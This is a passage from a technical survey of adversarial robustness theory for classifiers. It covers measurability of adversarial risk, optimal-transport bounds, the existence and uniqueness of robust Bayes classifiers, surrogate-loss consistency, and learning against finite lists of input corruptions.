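The point −ε is in the closed expansion but not in the Minkowski one. An input there can move as far as 0 within the budget, but 0 is not in A. The closed expansion therefore counts an attack that would exceed the budget. If all inputs with label 0 are at −ε, they add ½ to the risk under the closed expansion and nothing under the Minkowski expansion.

Every probability distribution on a metric space assigns a probability to each Borel set. The Borel sets are those built from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. An open expansion is always open and a closed one is always closed, so both are Borel. The Minkowski expansion is a union of possibly uncountably many balls, and these rules do not guarantee that such a union is Borel. On a line it is still Borel, because a union of intervals of length 2ε is an open set plus at most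 countably many endpoints.

In three dimensions it can fail. Pydi and Jog start from a known fact, that a Borel set S in the plane can have a shadow on the horizontal axis that isn't Borel. They take such a set inside the strip where the vertical coordinate is between −ε and ε, and bend the strip into half a cylinder:

(x₁, x₂) → (x₁, x₂, √(ε² − x₂²))

Let A be the bent copy of S. Each point (x₁, x₂, x₃) of A is at distance ε from the axis point (x₁, 0, 0) and further from every other axis point. So the adversary can move (t, 0, 0) into A exactly when t is in the shadow of S. If A⊕ε were Borel, its intersection with the axis would be Borel too, and so would the shadow.

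A neural network has a continuous score, so the region where the score is positive is open and the rest is closed. In Euclidean space, Minkowski expansion keeps open sets open and closed sets closed, so the network's adversarial risk is well defined.

### Which spaces are safe

Pydi and Jog keep the Minkowski expansion and enlarge the family of sets that have a probability. This makes adversarial risk well defined when the metric space is complete and separable. A space is complete if every sequence whose points get arbitrarily close to one another converges to a point of the space. It is separable if some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point. Euclidean space and the set of strings with the edit distance meet both conditions.

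The expansion A⊕ε is the shadow formed by the first members of all pairs (x, a) with a in A and dist(x, a) ≤ ε. In a complete separable space, the shadow of a Borel set is universally measurable, meaning that for any probability distribution it lies between two Borel sets of equal probability. The shadow's probability is defined as that shared value, so every Borel region has a well-defined adversarial risk.

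In Euclidean space, the three expansions give the same risk if the data have densities. The closed and open expansions of A differ only in the points at distance exactly ε from A. Any small ball around such a point contains a smaller ball, shifted towards A and a fixed fraction of the size, whose points are all closer than ε to A. The set of points at distance exactly ε therefore has holes at every small scale around each of its points, so it has zero volume.

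*On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) proved that universally measurable sets in Euclidean space stay universally measurable when expanded, so one can expand and shrink a set repeatedly without losing measurability. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) extended this from sets to functions, showing that the worst-case value of any universally measurable function over a ball is also universally measurable.

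The original version of Awasthi and colleagues' paper claimed measurability for arbitrary metric spaces. The corrected version withdraws the claim and requires a complete separable space. Without separability, the definition can break down even for an open region. Take two copies of the numbers from 0 to 1, called P and Q, with these distances:

- |s − t| between s and t in P;
- 2 between any two different points of Q;
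- 1 + |s − t| between s in P and t in Q.

These distances form a metric. Every point of Q is at least 1 away from every other point, so every subset of Q is open. Let N be a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that has no well-defined length, such as the one Giuseppe Vitali constructed in 1905. Let the classifier return 1 only on the copy of N in Q. With ε = 1, the adversary can move a point t of P into that region exactly when t belongs to N. If the inputs with label 0 are uniform on P, the probability of a successful attack would have to be the length of N, which doesn't exist.

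*Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Morris and Murray, 2024) avoids the difficulty by using open balls. The adversary may then move an input by any distance less than ε, but not by exactly ε. A union of open balls is open, so this version of adversarial risk is well defined in every metric space. However, an open ball of radius 0 is empty, so the formula no longer reduces to standard risk when ε is 0.

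### Four kinds of adversary

Another way around the problem is to restrict the adversary to strategies that are measurable from the start. Researchers have used several such restrictions alongside the usual definition:

| Adversary | What it chooses |
|---|---|
| Pointwise supremum | the worst replacement for each example separately |
| Transport maps | one measurable function per label, which moves no input further than ε |
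| Markov kernels | for each input and label, a probability distribution over replacements within ε |
| ∞-Wasserstein ball | for each label, a new distribution of inputs within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of the original |

The ∞-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest r such that moving mass by at most r can turn one distribution into the other.

A transport map is a kernel that always picks the same replacement for a given input, and applying a kernel produces a distribution inside the ∞-Wasserstein ball. The risk under transport maps is therefore at most the risk under kernels, which is at most the risk under the ball. When the pointwise supremum is measurable, the risk it defines is at least as large as all three, because none of the other adversaries moves an input further than ε.

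For a fixed classifier, the four risks are usually equal. Any mass that ends up in A after moving at most ε must have started in A⊕ε, so no distribution in the ball gives A a probability above p₀(A⊕ε). Pydi and Jog prove that a single measurable map can move all of A⊕ε into A, which attains this bound. The four risks are therefore equal for the 0-1 loss and any Borel region in a complete separable space. They are also equal for other upper semi-continuous losses, meaning those whose value at a point is never below the limit of their values at points approaching it.

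### Adversarial risk as distributionally robust optimisation

Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution in a specified set. Adversarial risk fits this framework because the pointwise adversary and the ∞-Wasserstein ball give the same risk. Its uncertainty set contains the distributions obtained from D by moving inputs at most ε without changing labels.

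Most work in the field measures the average movement instead. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance mass must travel to turn one distribution into another. A 1-Wasserstein ball resembles the shared budget of Xu and colleagues, because the adversary can leave some inputs alone and move others a long way. This ball contains the ∞-Wasserstein ball of the same radius, so the worst-case risk over it is at least as high.

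Adversarial risk can be much higher when the adversary's budget limits how far inputs move on average rather than how far each one moves. Suppose all inputs with label 1 are at 0, inputs with label 0 are uniform between 0 and 1, and the radius is ¼ for each class. The pointwise adversary, which can move each input by at most ¼, can make a label-0 input indistinguishable from the label-1 inputs only if it is at ½ or below, so the best classifier has an adversarial risk of ¼. An adversary with an average budget of ¼ can halve every label-0 input and spread the label-1 inputs evenly from 0 to ½. Each change moves inputs by ¼ on average, and together they make the classes identical, so no classifier can have a risk below ½. The distributions come from *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019), which uses a radius of ¾. At that radius the pointwise adversary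 can also make the classes identical, so the two risks are equal.

An upper bound on the risk over a 1-Wasserstein ball therefore also bounds adversarial risk. Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness*, used this to bound a neural network's adversarial risk by its ordinary loss plus a penalty. The penalty is the radius times a bound on how fast the loss can change as the input moves. They compute this rate bound by multiplying the bounds for each layer, which can make it far too large in a deep network.

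Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, removed the radius from training altogether. Their adversary can move an input z₀ anywhere but pays for the move, typically in proportion to the squared distance. The loss on one example becomes

φ(z₀) = max over z of { loss(z) − γ · dist(z, z₀)² }

where γ is a fixed price. Suppose the loss is z² and γ is 2. The best move is then to z = 2z₀, so an input at 1 moves by 1, an input at 3 moves by 3, and an input at 0 stays where it is. A ball of radius ε would treat the three inputs alike.

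The penalty makes the adversary's problem easy if the loss is smooth and γ is large enough for the penalty to outweigh any upward curvature in the loss. The expression in braces is then strongly concave, so it has a single peak that gradient steps find quickly. In the example this happens when γ exceeds 1; for smaller γ the adversary moves inputs off to infinity. The inner maximisation of Mądry and colleagues has no such guarantee, and Sinha and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard for networks with rectified linear units. They used smooth activation functions instead, and training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training methods.

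The penalised loss also gives an upper bound on adversarial risk. An adversary who moves every input by at most ε pays at most γε² on average, so

adversarial risk ≤ γε² + E[φ]

If every input is at 1 in the example, φ is 2² − 2 × 1² = 2 and the bound is 2 + 2ε². The true worst loss is (1 + ε)². Both are 4 at ε = 1, which is how far the penalised adversary moves the inputs. At ε = 0.5 the bound is 2.5 and the true worst loss is 2.25. The method guarantees only small to moderate robustness, because a larger radius requires a lower penalty, and at low penalties the problem is no longer concave. Later work has kept this formulation. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) proves that a single measurable map attains the worst case for its version of the penalised problem.

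### The lowest risk any classifier can achieve

Once adversarial risk is well defined, we can ask how low it can be for a given pair of classes. Suppose the classes are equally likely, and pair all the mass of p₀ with all the mass of p₁. Every pair at most 2ε apart causes at least one error, because the adversary can move both inputs to their midpoint.

The lower bound is highest when the pairing has as few pairs as possible that are more than 2ε apart. Let Dε be the smallest possible fraction of such pairs. Dε is an optimal transport cost, the lowest total cost of moving the mass of p₀ onto p₁ when a move has cost 1 if it is longer than 2ε and cost 0 otherwise. Every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least ½(1 − Dε).

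To prove that this value is achievable, Pydi and Jog use a theorem of Volker Strassen from 1965:

Dε = largest value of p₁(A) − p₀(points within 2ε of A), over closed sets A

Take a set A that attains this maximum, or comes very close to it, and let the classifier return 1 on all points within ε of A and 0 elsewhere. Inputs in A with label 1 are then safe, because their whole balls lie inside the region labelled 1. The adversary can attack an input with label 0 only if it is within 2ε of A. The risk is at most

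½ [ 1 − p₁(A) + p₀(points within 2ε of A) ] = ½(1 − Dε)

so the lower bound and the upper bound meet.

For example, suppose the inputs with label 0 are at 0 and 3, those with label 1 are at 1 and 10, and each point has mass ¼. If ε is 0.5, a pair has cost 0 when its two points are at most 1 apart.

| Pairing | Distances | Fraction of pairs more than 1 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 with 1, and 3 with 10 | 1 and 7 | ½ |
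| 0 with 10, and 3 with 1 | 10 and 2 | 1 |

The smaller fraction is ½, and splitting the mass between the two pairings can't improve on it, so the lowest adversarial risk is ½(1 − ½) = ¼. A classifier that returns 1 only from 5 upwards achieves this, since its only error is on the input at 1. Zero risk is possible for any ε below 0.5. The lowest risk stays at ¼ until ε reaches 3.5, when the adversary can also merge 3 with 10 and the lowest risk rises to ½.

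Pydi and Jog later extended the formula to classes of unequal size. All the mass of the less common class must be paired, which leaves some of the more common class unpaired. If label 0 is twice as likely as the other label in the example, the input at 1 has probability 1/6 and can still be paired with 0, so the lowest risk is 1/6.

The formula requires a point within ε of both members of a close pair. Normed spaces always have one, but some metric spaces don't. Suppose a space consists of two points at distance 1, one for each class. With ε = 0.5 the adversary can't move either point, so the lowest risk is zero, but the formula gives ½. Pydi and Jog state the extended result for every complete separable space, which is too broad, but the result does hold in spaces with their midpoint property, where any two points have a point halfway between them.

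Pydi and Jog computed the bound for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets and found that it is positive at some radii, so no classifier can be right about every training image under attack at those radii. But at the usual ℓ∞ radii, the classes are far enough apart that the bound for the images themselves is practically zero, so it doesn't explain the errors of today's networks.

### Does it matter who moves first?

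The learner and the adversary play a zero-sum game, as with a finite list of corruptions, but here both have infinitely many options. In adversarial risk, the learner chooses a classifier first. If the adversary must instead first choose the altered distributions, p₀′ and p₁′, the learner can pick the best classifier for them. That classifier's error is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that p₀′ and p₁′ assign to any one set. The adversary therefore makes the two distributions as similar as the radius allows.

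In the four-point example, the adversary moves the inputs at 0 and 1 to 0.5 and leaves the others in place. The altered classes share half their mass, so TV is ½ and the error is ¼, the same as before. Pydi and Jog prove that the order of play does not change the game's value in a complete separable space with the midpoint property. In Euclidean space, they also prove that the game has a pure Nash equilibrium, a classifier and a pair of altered distributions that are best responses to each other. In the other spaces, they guarantee only approximate equilibria, to any desired accuracy.

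The adversary may need to split the mass at a single point to reach equilibrium. Let all inputs with label 0 be at 0, let half of those with label 1 be at −1 and half at 1, and let ε be 0.5. An adversary that sends half the mass at 0 to −0.5 and half to 0.5 can make the classes identical and force an error of ½. A transport map must send all the mass at 0 to one place, and only half of the label-1 inputs can be moved there. If an adversary limited to maps moves first, the learner can reduce the error to ¼. Maps can do as much harm to a fixed classifier as kernels, which can split mass, but they are weaker when the adversary has to commit first.

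### Does a best classifier exist, and is it unique?

The lowest risk might be a limit that classifiers approach but never attain. Without an adversary this can't happen, because the Bayes classifier attains the minimum by picking the more probable label at each point. With an adversary, the loss at a point depends on the classifier's labels throughout the ball around it, so one can't choose each point's label separately.

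Awasthi and colleagues prove that a best robust classifier exists in Euclidean space, for the closed balls of any norm, as long as at least one class has a density. The original version of their theorem lacked that condition. Pydi and Jog's equilibrium theorem uses a different method to show that a best robust classifier exists in Euclidean space without the density condition. Awasthi and colleagues left open whether one exists when the adversary rotates inputs or rescales each coordinate.

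The proof also shows that we can always choose a best classifier for which every point labelled 1 lies in some ball of radius ε that is entirely labelled 1. If a region labelled 1 contains no such ball, the adversary can push every input whose true label is 1 out of it, so the region prevents no errors. The adversary can also move inputs whose true label is 0 into the region, so relabelling it 0 cannot raise the risk.

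There can be more than one best classifier. Suppose the two classes are normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means −1 and 1. At ε = 0.5, the adversary's best response is to shift them towards each other, to means −0.5 and 0.5. A threshold at 0 is the best classifier, with an adversarial risk of 31% against a standard risk of 16%. At ε = 1, the adversary can shift both means to 0. Always predicting class 0, always predicting class 1 and using a threshold at 0 then all have a risk of ½, the lowest possible.

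In *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), Natalie Frank defined the best classifier as unique if all best classifiers are equivalent. Two best classifiers with regions A and B are equivalent if every Borel region that contains A ∩ B and lies inside A ∪ B is also best. For two normal distributions with equal variances, the best classifier is unique in this sense exactly when ε is less than half the distance between the means. If the means are equal and the variances differ, it is unique for every ε. Frank also found a distribution whose ordinary Bayes classifier is unique but whose adversarial Bayes classifier is not unique for any ε above zero.

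### When minimising a training loss fails

This form of uniqueness determines whether surrogate losses are consistent. Learners minimise a surrogate, such as the hinge loss, because minimising the number of errors directly is computationally intractable. A surrogate is consistent if any sequence of classifiers that drives its risk to the minimum also drives the 0-1 risk to the minimum. Most convex losses are consistent without an adversary, but Meunier and co-workers proved that no convex loss is consistent for every distribution when there is an adversary.

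For example, suppose the inputs of both classes are uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, and ε is 1. The classes are indistinguishable, so the lowest adversarial risk is ½, achieved by always predicting the same class. Suppose a classifier instead gives the score 1/n for positive x and −1/n otherwise. The adversary can always move the input to where the score has the wrong sign, so the hinge loss is 1 + 1/n on every example. As n grows, this approaches 1, the lowest average hinge loss possible here. Yet the adversary still causes an error on every example, so the adversarial risk stays at 1 rather than approaching ½.

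Capping the hinge loss at 1 fixes the problem. A score of 2 everywhere then has a loss of 0 on one class and 1 on the other, for an average of ½, while the bad classifiers still have a loss of 1. The general condition for consistency is that, when both labels are equally likely, some score has a lower average loss than a score of zero. Convex losses can't meet this condition, because the average of a convex function's values at a score and its negative is never less than its value at zero. The drawback of capping is that the loss is no longer convex, even for a linear classifier.

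*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that, if the data have a density, a typical convex loss is consistent for a distribution exactly when the best robust classifier is unique in the sense above. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) restates uniqueness as an equivalent condition on the adversary, that under some optimal attack the inputs where both labels are equally probable have probability zero. For the normal distributions at ε = 0.5, the labels are equally probable after the attack only at 0, so the hinge loss is consistent. At ε = 1 they are equally probable everywhere, so the hinge loss is not consistent.

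Consistency also holds whenever the lowest adversarial risk is zero. This appears to be true of image datasets whose classes are more than 2ε apart, so inconsistency is probably not the main obstacle there. The theory also assumes that the learner can choose any function, which isn't true of a network of fixed size.

### More than two classes

With more than two classes, pairs of inputs are not enough to determine the lowest risk, so García Trillos and co-workers use multimarginal optimal transport, which matches mass from all the classes at once. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) studies the same problem for losses other than the 0-1 loss.

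With more than two classes, choosing labels at random can also reduce the classifier's risk. Suppose three equally likely classes lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 2, and ε is 1. The adversary can move any two corners to the midpoint between them, but no point is within reach of all three. A corner is safe only if both neighbouring midpoints have its label, so at most one corner can be safe and every deterministic classifier has a risk of at least ⅔. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels at each midpoint is wrong only half the time, provided the adversary can't predict its choice. An adversary who moves first can split each class evenly between its two midpoints and force an error of ½, but no more. Randomness doesn't help with two classes in Euclidean space, because a pure equilibrium exists.

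### The shape of the best classifier

For small radii, recent work gives a more detailed description of the best robust classifier. Morris and Murray, building on Bungert and co-workers, write

adversarial risk = standard risk + ε × perimeter

The perimeter here is the probability of drawing an input that the classifier gets right but the adversary can make it get wrong, divided by ε. These inputs lie in a thin band along the decision boundary, so as ε shrinks, the perimeter approaches the length of the boundary, weighted by how much data lies near it. Minimising adversarial risk therefore favours short boundaries, even if they lead to some extra errors.

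In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) bound how far adversarial training moves the decision boundary from that of the Bayes classifier. They assume continuous densities and a gap between the classes that grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. In any bounded part of the space, the two classifiers then differ by at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth.

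A rough calculation in two dimensions explains the exponents. Cutting a corner off the boundary to a depth h shortens the boundary by about h, which reduces the risk by about εh. The cut also misclassifies an area of about h², where the densities differ by about h, which adds about h³ to the risk. These two effects balance when h is about √ε. Along a smooth curve, shifting the boundary by h reduces the risk by about εh per unit of length and adds about h², so the effects balance when h is about ε.

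An earlier estimate was ε^(1/(d+2)), which is nearly uninformative when the dimension d is high. With ε = 0.01 and 784 pixels, it is 0.99, whereas √ε is 0.1. The constants in the new bounds still depend on the dimension and the data. Morris and colleagues conclude that robust classifiers can stay close to the Bayes classifier if the hypothesis class is flexible enough, and that robustness and accuracy conflicted in earlier examples because the learner was restricted to simple classifiers.

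The version of the result for finite training sets requires enough examples to fill the space densely. That number grows like ε^(−Cd), with C between 1.5 and 3. For images with 784 pixels (d = 784) and ε = 0.1, it is more than 10^1,176, so the result doesn't explain what happens when people train on real images.

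## What changes when the adversary picks from a finite list of corruptions?

Most of the sets U(x) so far have been balls in a metric space. In *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*, Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015) let U(x) be any list of at most k possible corruptions of x, so they needed no metric. The learner knows every list, but the classifier sees only the corrupted input and has to predict the label of the original. They minimised the expectation of a maximum over U(x) two years before Mądry and colleagues' paper.

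### Lists instead of balls

Feige and colleagues introduce the problem with a firm that awards bonuses on the basis of records that a manager can adjust, for instance by rounding the hours an employee worked. Suppose an employee deserves a bonus for 42 hours or more, and the manager may round the true figure down or up to a multiple of 5. Six employees are equally likely:

| True hours | Deserves a bonus | Possible records |
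|---|---|---|
| 33 | no | 30 or 35 |
| 38 | no | 35 or 40 |
| 41 | no | 40 or 45 |
| 43 | yes | 40 or 45 |
| 47 | yes | 45 or 50 |
| 49 | yes | 45 or 50 |

The manager can turn 41 into 45 but not into 42, so no ball around 41 on the number line matches this list. The list also omits the true figure, so the firm never sees it. If the firm pays a bonus for a record of 45 or more, the manager can cause an error on 41 by rounding up and on 43 by rounding down, so the adversarial risk is 2/6.

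The adversary is weaker in an earlier model from *Robust Probabilistic Inference*, by Yishay Mansour, Aviad Rubinstein and Moshe Tennenholtz, because it must choose one modification rule from a finite set before the input appears. The risk is found by averaging the loss over inputs for each rule, then taking the maximum over rules. A manager who must always round down causes an error only on 43, and one who must always round up causes an error only on 41, so the worst rule gives a risk of 1/6.

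Rules can also describe the stronger adversary, but each combination of choices needs a separate rule. Six employees with two records each need 2⁶ = 64 rules, and a set of |X| inputs with k corruptions each needs k^|X|. Mansour and co-workers' algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of rules, which makes it too slow to be useful here, so Feige and colleagues needed a different algorithm.

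### The risk as a zero-sum game

Let the learner choose a mixture Q, which gives each hypothesis in the class H a probability, and draw a hypothesis h from it to classify each input. The adversary knows Q but not the result of the draw. The learner's risk is then

risk of Q = E[ max { probability under Q that h(z) ≠ y : z ∈ U(x) } ]

The adversary can also randomise, by choosing a distribution P over the corruptions of each input. The result is a zero-sum game, and by von Neumann's minimax theorem the order of play doesn't affect its value:

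min over Q of max over P of E[error] = max over P of min over Q of E[error]

The right-hand side suggests an algorithm. Once P is fixed, the corrupted inputs and their labels follow an ordinary distribution, and the learner's best reply is the hypothesis with the lowest ordinary error on that distribution. An empirical risk minimiser can find this hypothesis on a training set without being modified to handle an adversary.

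Mixing can make a large difference. Take one input with three corruptions, a, b and c, and three hypotheses that each fail on a different one:

| Classifier | Error at a | Error at b | Error at c | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| h₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Random choice among the three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Majority vote of the three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

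No mixture can do better than 1/3, because an adversary who picks a, b and c with equal probability makes every hypothesis wrong a third of the time. The value of the game is therefore 1/3. The majority vote does better because it is a new classifier, which may lie outside H, rather than a mixture of hypotheses in H.

Voting isn't always an improvement. If two of the three hypotheses failed at a, a random choice would have a loss of 2/3 and the majority vote a loss of 1. But the vote's risk is at most twice the mixture's, since the vote is wrong only where hypotheses with at least half of the mixture's weight are wrong.

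The random choice also has to stay secret. If the firm drew h₁ once and used it all year, a manager who found out would choose a every time, and the loss would be 1 again.

### Solving the game with an ordinary learner

Feige and colleagues solve the game on a training set of m examples by adapting a method for playing repeated games:

1. Give every corruption of every training example a weight of 1.
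2. Within each example, divide the weights by their total to turn them into probabilities.
3. Pass all the corrupted inputs to an ordinary learner, with these probabilities and the original labels. It returns the hypothesis with the lowest weighted error.
4. Multiply the weight of every corruption that fools this hypothesis by 1 + η, where η is a small positive number.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds, and output a random choice among the T hypotheses.

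In the three-hypothesis example, with η = 1 to keep the numbers simple, the weights develop as follows:

| Round | Weights of a, b, c | Weighted errors of h₁, h₂, h₃ | Learner returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | h₁ |
| 2 | 2, 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | h₂ |
| 3 | 2, 2, 1 | 2/5, 2/5, 1/5 | h₃ |
| 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | h₁ |

Ties go to the lowest-numbered hypothesis. After three rounds the output is an equal mixture of the three hypotheses, which is optimal. If the learner and adversary took turns playing their best replies, they would cycle. The learner would move to h₂ after the adversary chose a, the adversary would then choose b, and every new hypothesis would have a loss of 1.

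The proof that this works in general compares two ways of measuring the weights on one example. Let Fₜ be the weighted error in round t. The total weight starts at k and grows by a factor of 1 + ηFₜ, which is at most e^(ηFₜ). A corruption that has fooled L of the T hypotheses has a weight of (1 + η)^L, and this can't exceed the total:

(1 + η)^L ≤ k · e^(η(F₁ + … + F_T))

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 + η) ≥ η − η², we get

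L/T ≤ (average of the Fₜ) + η + ln k/(ηT)

For the most damaging corruption, L/T is the adversarial loss of the final mixture. Averaged over the training examples, the Fₜ can't exceed the value of the game, because each hypothesis was the best reply to its round's weights. With η = √(ln k/T), the other two terms add up to 2√(ln k/T). So after 4 ln k/α² rounds, the mixture's adversarial loss on the training set is within α of the best possible.

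With k = 100 and α = 0.05, that is about 7,400 calls to the ordinary learner. Feige and colleagues give the number of rounds as 4m ln k/α², which would be 74 million for m = 10,000 training examples. The extra factor of m is unnecessary if α refers to the average error, because each example has its own weights and all of them improve in parallel.

The result reduces the adversarial problem to the ordinary one, so anyone who can minimise ordinary error over H can also find a nearly optimal mixture against the adversary. For neural networks, minimising ordinary error exactly is already infeasible, so the guarantee would hold only as far as training comes close to the minimum.

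### How the data required depends on k

A mixture needs to do well on new inputs as well as on the training set. If H is finite and the learner outputs a single hypothesis, the amount of data needed to generalise does not depend on k, the number of corruptions. The adversarial loss of one hypothesis on one example is 0 or 1 however long the list is, so Hoeffding's inequality applies just as it does without an adversary. With 1,000 hypotheses, about 2,120 examples are enough to estimate all their adversarial risks to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

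Mixtures are harder because there are infinitely many of them. Feige and colleagues approximate each one by the simple average of N hypotheses drawn from it, where N is proportional to 1/α². There are at most |H|^N such averages, and covering them all takes a number of examples proportional to N log|H|/α². This gives their bound of

log(|H|/δ)/α⁴

For 1,000 hypotheses and the same accuracy, the formula gives about 1.6 million examples. The formula doesn't include k, but it seems from the proof that it should, because the short average has to match the mixture at all k corruptions of an input at once. This should multiply N by roughly log k.

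The bound is useless if H is infinite, as it is for thresholds on a line. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2019), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, replaced log|H| with the VC dimension v and improved the dependence on α. Their bound is proportional to

k log k · v/α²

plus a term for the confidence level. It comes from treating the adversarial loss as a k-fold maximum. Number the corruptions of each input from 1 to k. A hypothesis then has k ordinary losses on each example, one for each position in the list, and its adversarial loss is the largest of them.

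We can see how k enters by counting patterns of losses. A class of VC dimension v can label n ≥ v points in at most (en/v)^v ways. On m examples, a single hypothesis labels all km corrupted inputs, so the maximum of the k losses has at most (ekm/v)^v patterns. If we let a different hypothesis produce each of the k losses, each position in the list would have at most (em/v)^v patterns, and the bound for the maximum would be (em/v)^(kv), which is far larger.

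To shatter m examples, the adversarial losses must produce all 2^m patterns. Each count therefore limits the VC dimension of the class of adversarial losses:

| Corruptions k | Limit if the k losses come from separate hypotheses | Limit if they come from one hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77v | 7.7v |
| 1,000 | 15,300v | 15.3v |
| 1 million | 26 million v | 26v |
| 10⁷⁹ | 2.7 × 10⁸¹ v | 272v |

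The limit for separate hypotheses is always k times the other limit, so it grows like k log k rather than log k. The value of k in the last row is roughly the number of ways to delete 50 pixels from an MNIST image.

In the same year, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, reported that their own method, which works differently, needs an amount of data that grows only roughly as log k. The journal version of Attias and colleagues' work, *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022), appeared later. Montasser credits it with a bound of v log k/α for the realisable setting, up to further logarithmic factors, from a single run of RERM. (His own bagging method removes even the log k.)

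For mixtures, the journal version's bound still has a factor of k. It is proportional to kv/α² times log(kv) raised to a power slightly above 3/2, which is a little weaker than the 2019 bound. The average loss of a mixture can be any number between 0 and 1, so counting patterns of zeros and ones is no longer enough to prove the bound. Attias and colleagues instead bound the Rademacher complexity of k-fold maxima. Rademacher complexity measures how closely the functions in a class can match random noise.

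If the aim is only to match the best single hypothesis in H, a learner facing a short list of corruptions has no statistical need for a mixture, because RERM returns a member of H and the log k bound applies to it. Montasser and colleagues point out that Attias and colleagues' method uses a mixture for computational reasons. RERM requires finding one hypothesis that withstands all the corruptions together, while the reweighting algorithm requires only low weighted error.

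### When the distribution is known

Feige and colleagues also studied a learner who knows the distribution of the original inputs, can look up the true label of any of them, and may use any function as a classifier. This learner has nothing to estimate, and the game has an exact solution in terms of graphs.

Draw a node for every original input, and connect two inputs with different labels if some corruption is on both of their lists. In the bonus example, four pairs are connected:

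- 38 and 43, which can both become 40;
- 41 and 43, which can both become 40 or 45;
- 41 and 47, which can both become 45;
- 41 and 49, which can both become 45.

A matching is a set of connections that share no node. The adversary can turn both ends of each connection in the matching into the same record, and any classifier is then wrong about one of them. Matching 38 with 43 and 41 with 47 forces two errors. The choice of matching matters, because matching 41 with 43 leaves no other connected pair to match and forces only one error.

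A vertex cover is a set of nodes that includes at least one end of every connection. Here {41, 43} is a cover. The learner accepts errors on the inputs in the cover and protects all the others. For each record, it looks at the inputs outside the cover that could have produced it. These always agree on the label, because two that disagreed would share a connection with neither end in the cover. A record of 40 could come from 38, so the learner predicts no bonus, while 45 could come from 47 or 49, so it predicts a bonus. This gives the rule from the start of this section, with its two errors.

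In a graph like this one, with connections only between two groups, the largest matching and the smallest vertex cover always have the same size. Both strategies are therefore optimal, and the lowest possible risk is 2/6. The learner's strategy uses no randomness. In the three-hypothesis example, the learner needed a mixture only because H didn't contain the majority vote.

If the inputs aren't equally likely, the learner wants the cover with the lowest total probability. Suppose 41 has probability 0.5 and the other five have 0.1 each. The cover {41, 43} now has a total probability of 0.6, while {43, 47, 49} has only 0.3. The learner should pay a bonus only for a record of 50. The adversary's best reply is a fractional matching, which can split the probability of 41 among several partners. It assigns 0.1 to each of 41's connections with 43, 47 and 49, for a total of 0.3.

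This is the same argument as for the optimal transport formula for the lowest adversarial risk in a metric space, but missing midpoints are not a problem here because the graph connects two inputs only if both can be corrupted into the same input.

The graph has a node for every possible input, which is far too many if the inputs are strings of 100 bits. Feige and colleagues therefore compute the answer only for the corrupted input z that has arrived. They assume that at most k originals could have produced any z. The algorithm checks whether each of these originals belongs to a nearly minimal cover by exploring a small part of the graph around it. If it finds an original outside the cover, it returns that original's label.

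The expected weight of the cover is at most 1 + 1/ℓ times the weight of the matching, where ℓ limits how far the algorithm looks. When all inputs are equally likely, a query about the matching takes time proportional to the fourth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. For 100-bit strings, this is about 10⁸ steps instead of 10³⁰, ignoring constant factors. These factors depend on k and ℓ, and Feige and colleagues concede that they might be prohibitively large.

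### Which steps need the whole list

The sample bounds use only the number k, so nobody has to write the list out to apply them. The algorithms do need the list:

| Task | What the computer has to go through |
|---|---|
| Find the adversarial loss of a classifier on one example | k corruptions |
| Run one round of reweighting | km corruptions, each with its own weight |
| Predict a label with a vertex cover | up to k originals of z, each with up to k² neighbours in the graph |

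This is practical for short lists, such as the 231 strings within one edit of "cash". With 10,000 training words of similar length, each round would involve about 2.3 million weighted strings.

An ℓ∞ ball around a digital photograph is also a finite list, because pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. With a radius of 8, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 options, so the list can have about 10^3,780 entries, too many for any computer to store a weight for each.

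Sometimes we can find the worst corruption without checking every one on the list, as we could when features were deleted from a linear classifier's input. Finding it is enough to calculate the adversarial loss, but not to run the reweighting algorithm as it stands, which needs the weight of every corruption.

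## Does a huge set of corruptions require more training data?

When each input has k possible corruptions, the best bounds for RERM grow with log k. This factor is small when k is small, but the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image holds up to 17^3,072 images, so the natural logarithm of k can reach about 8,700. A bound proportional to v log k/α is then thousands of times larger than the bound for ordinary learning.

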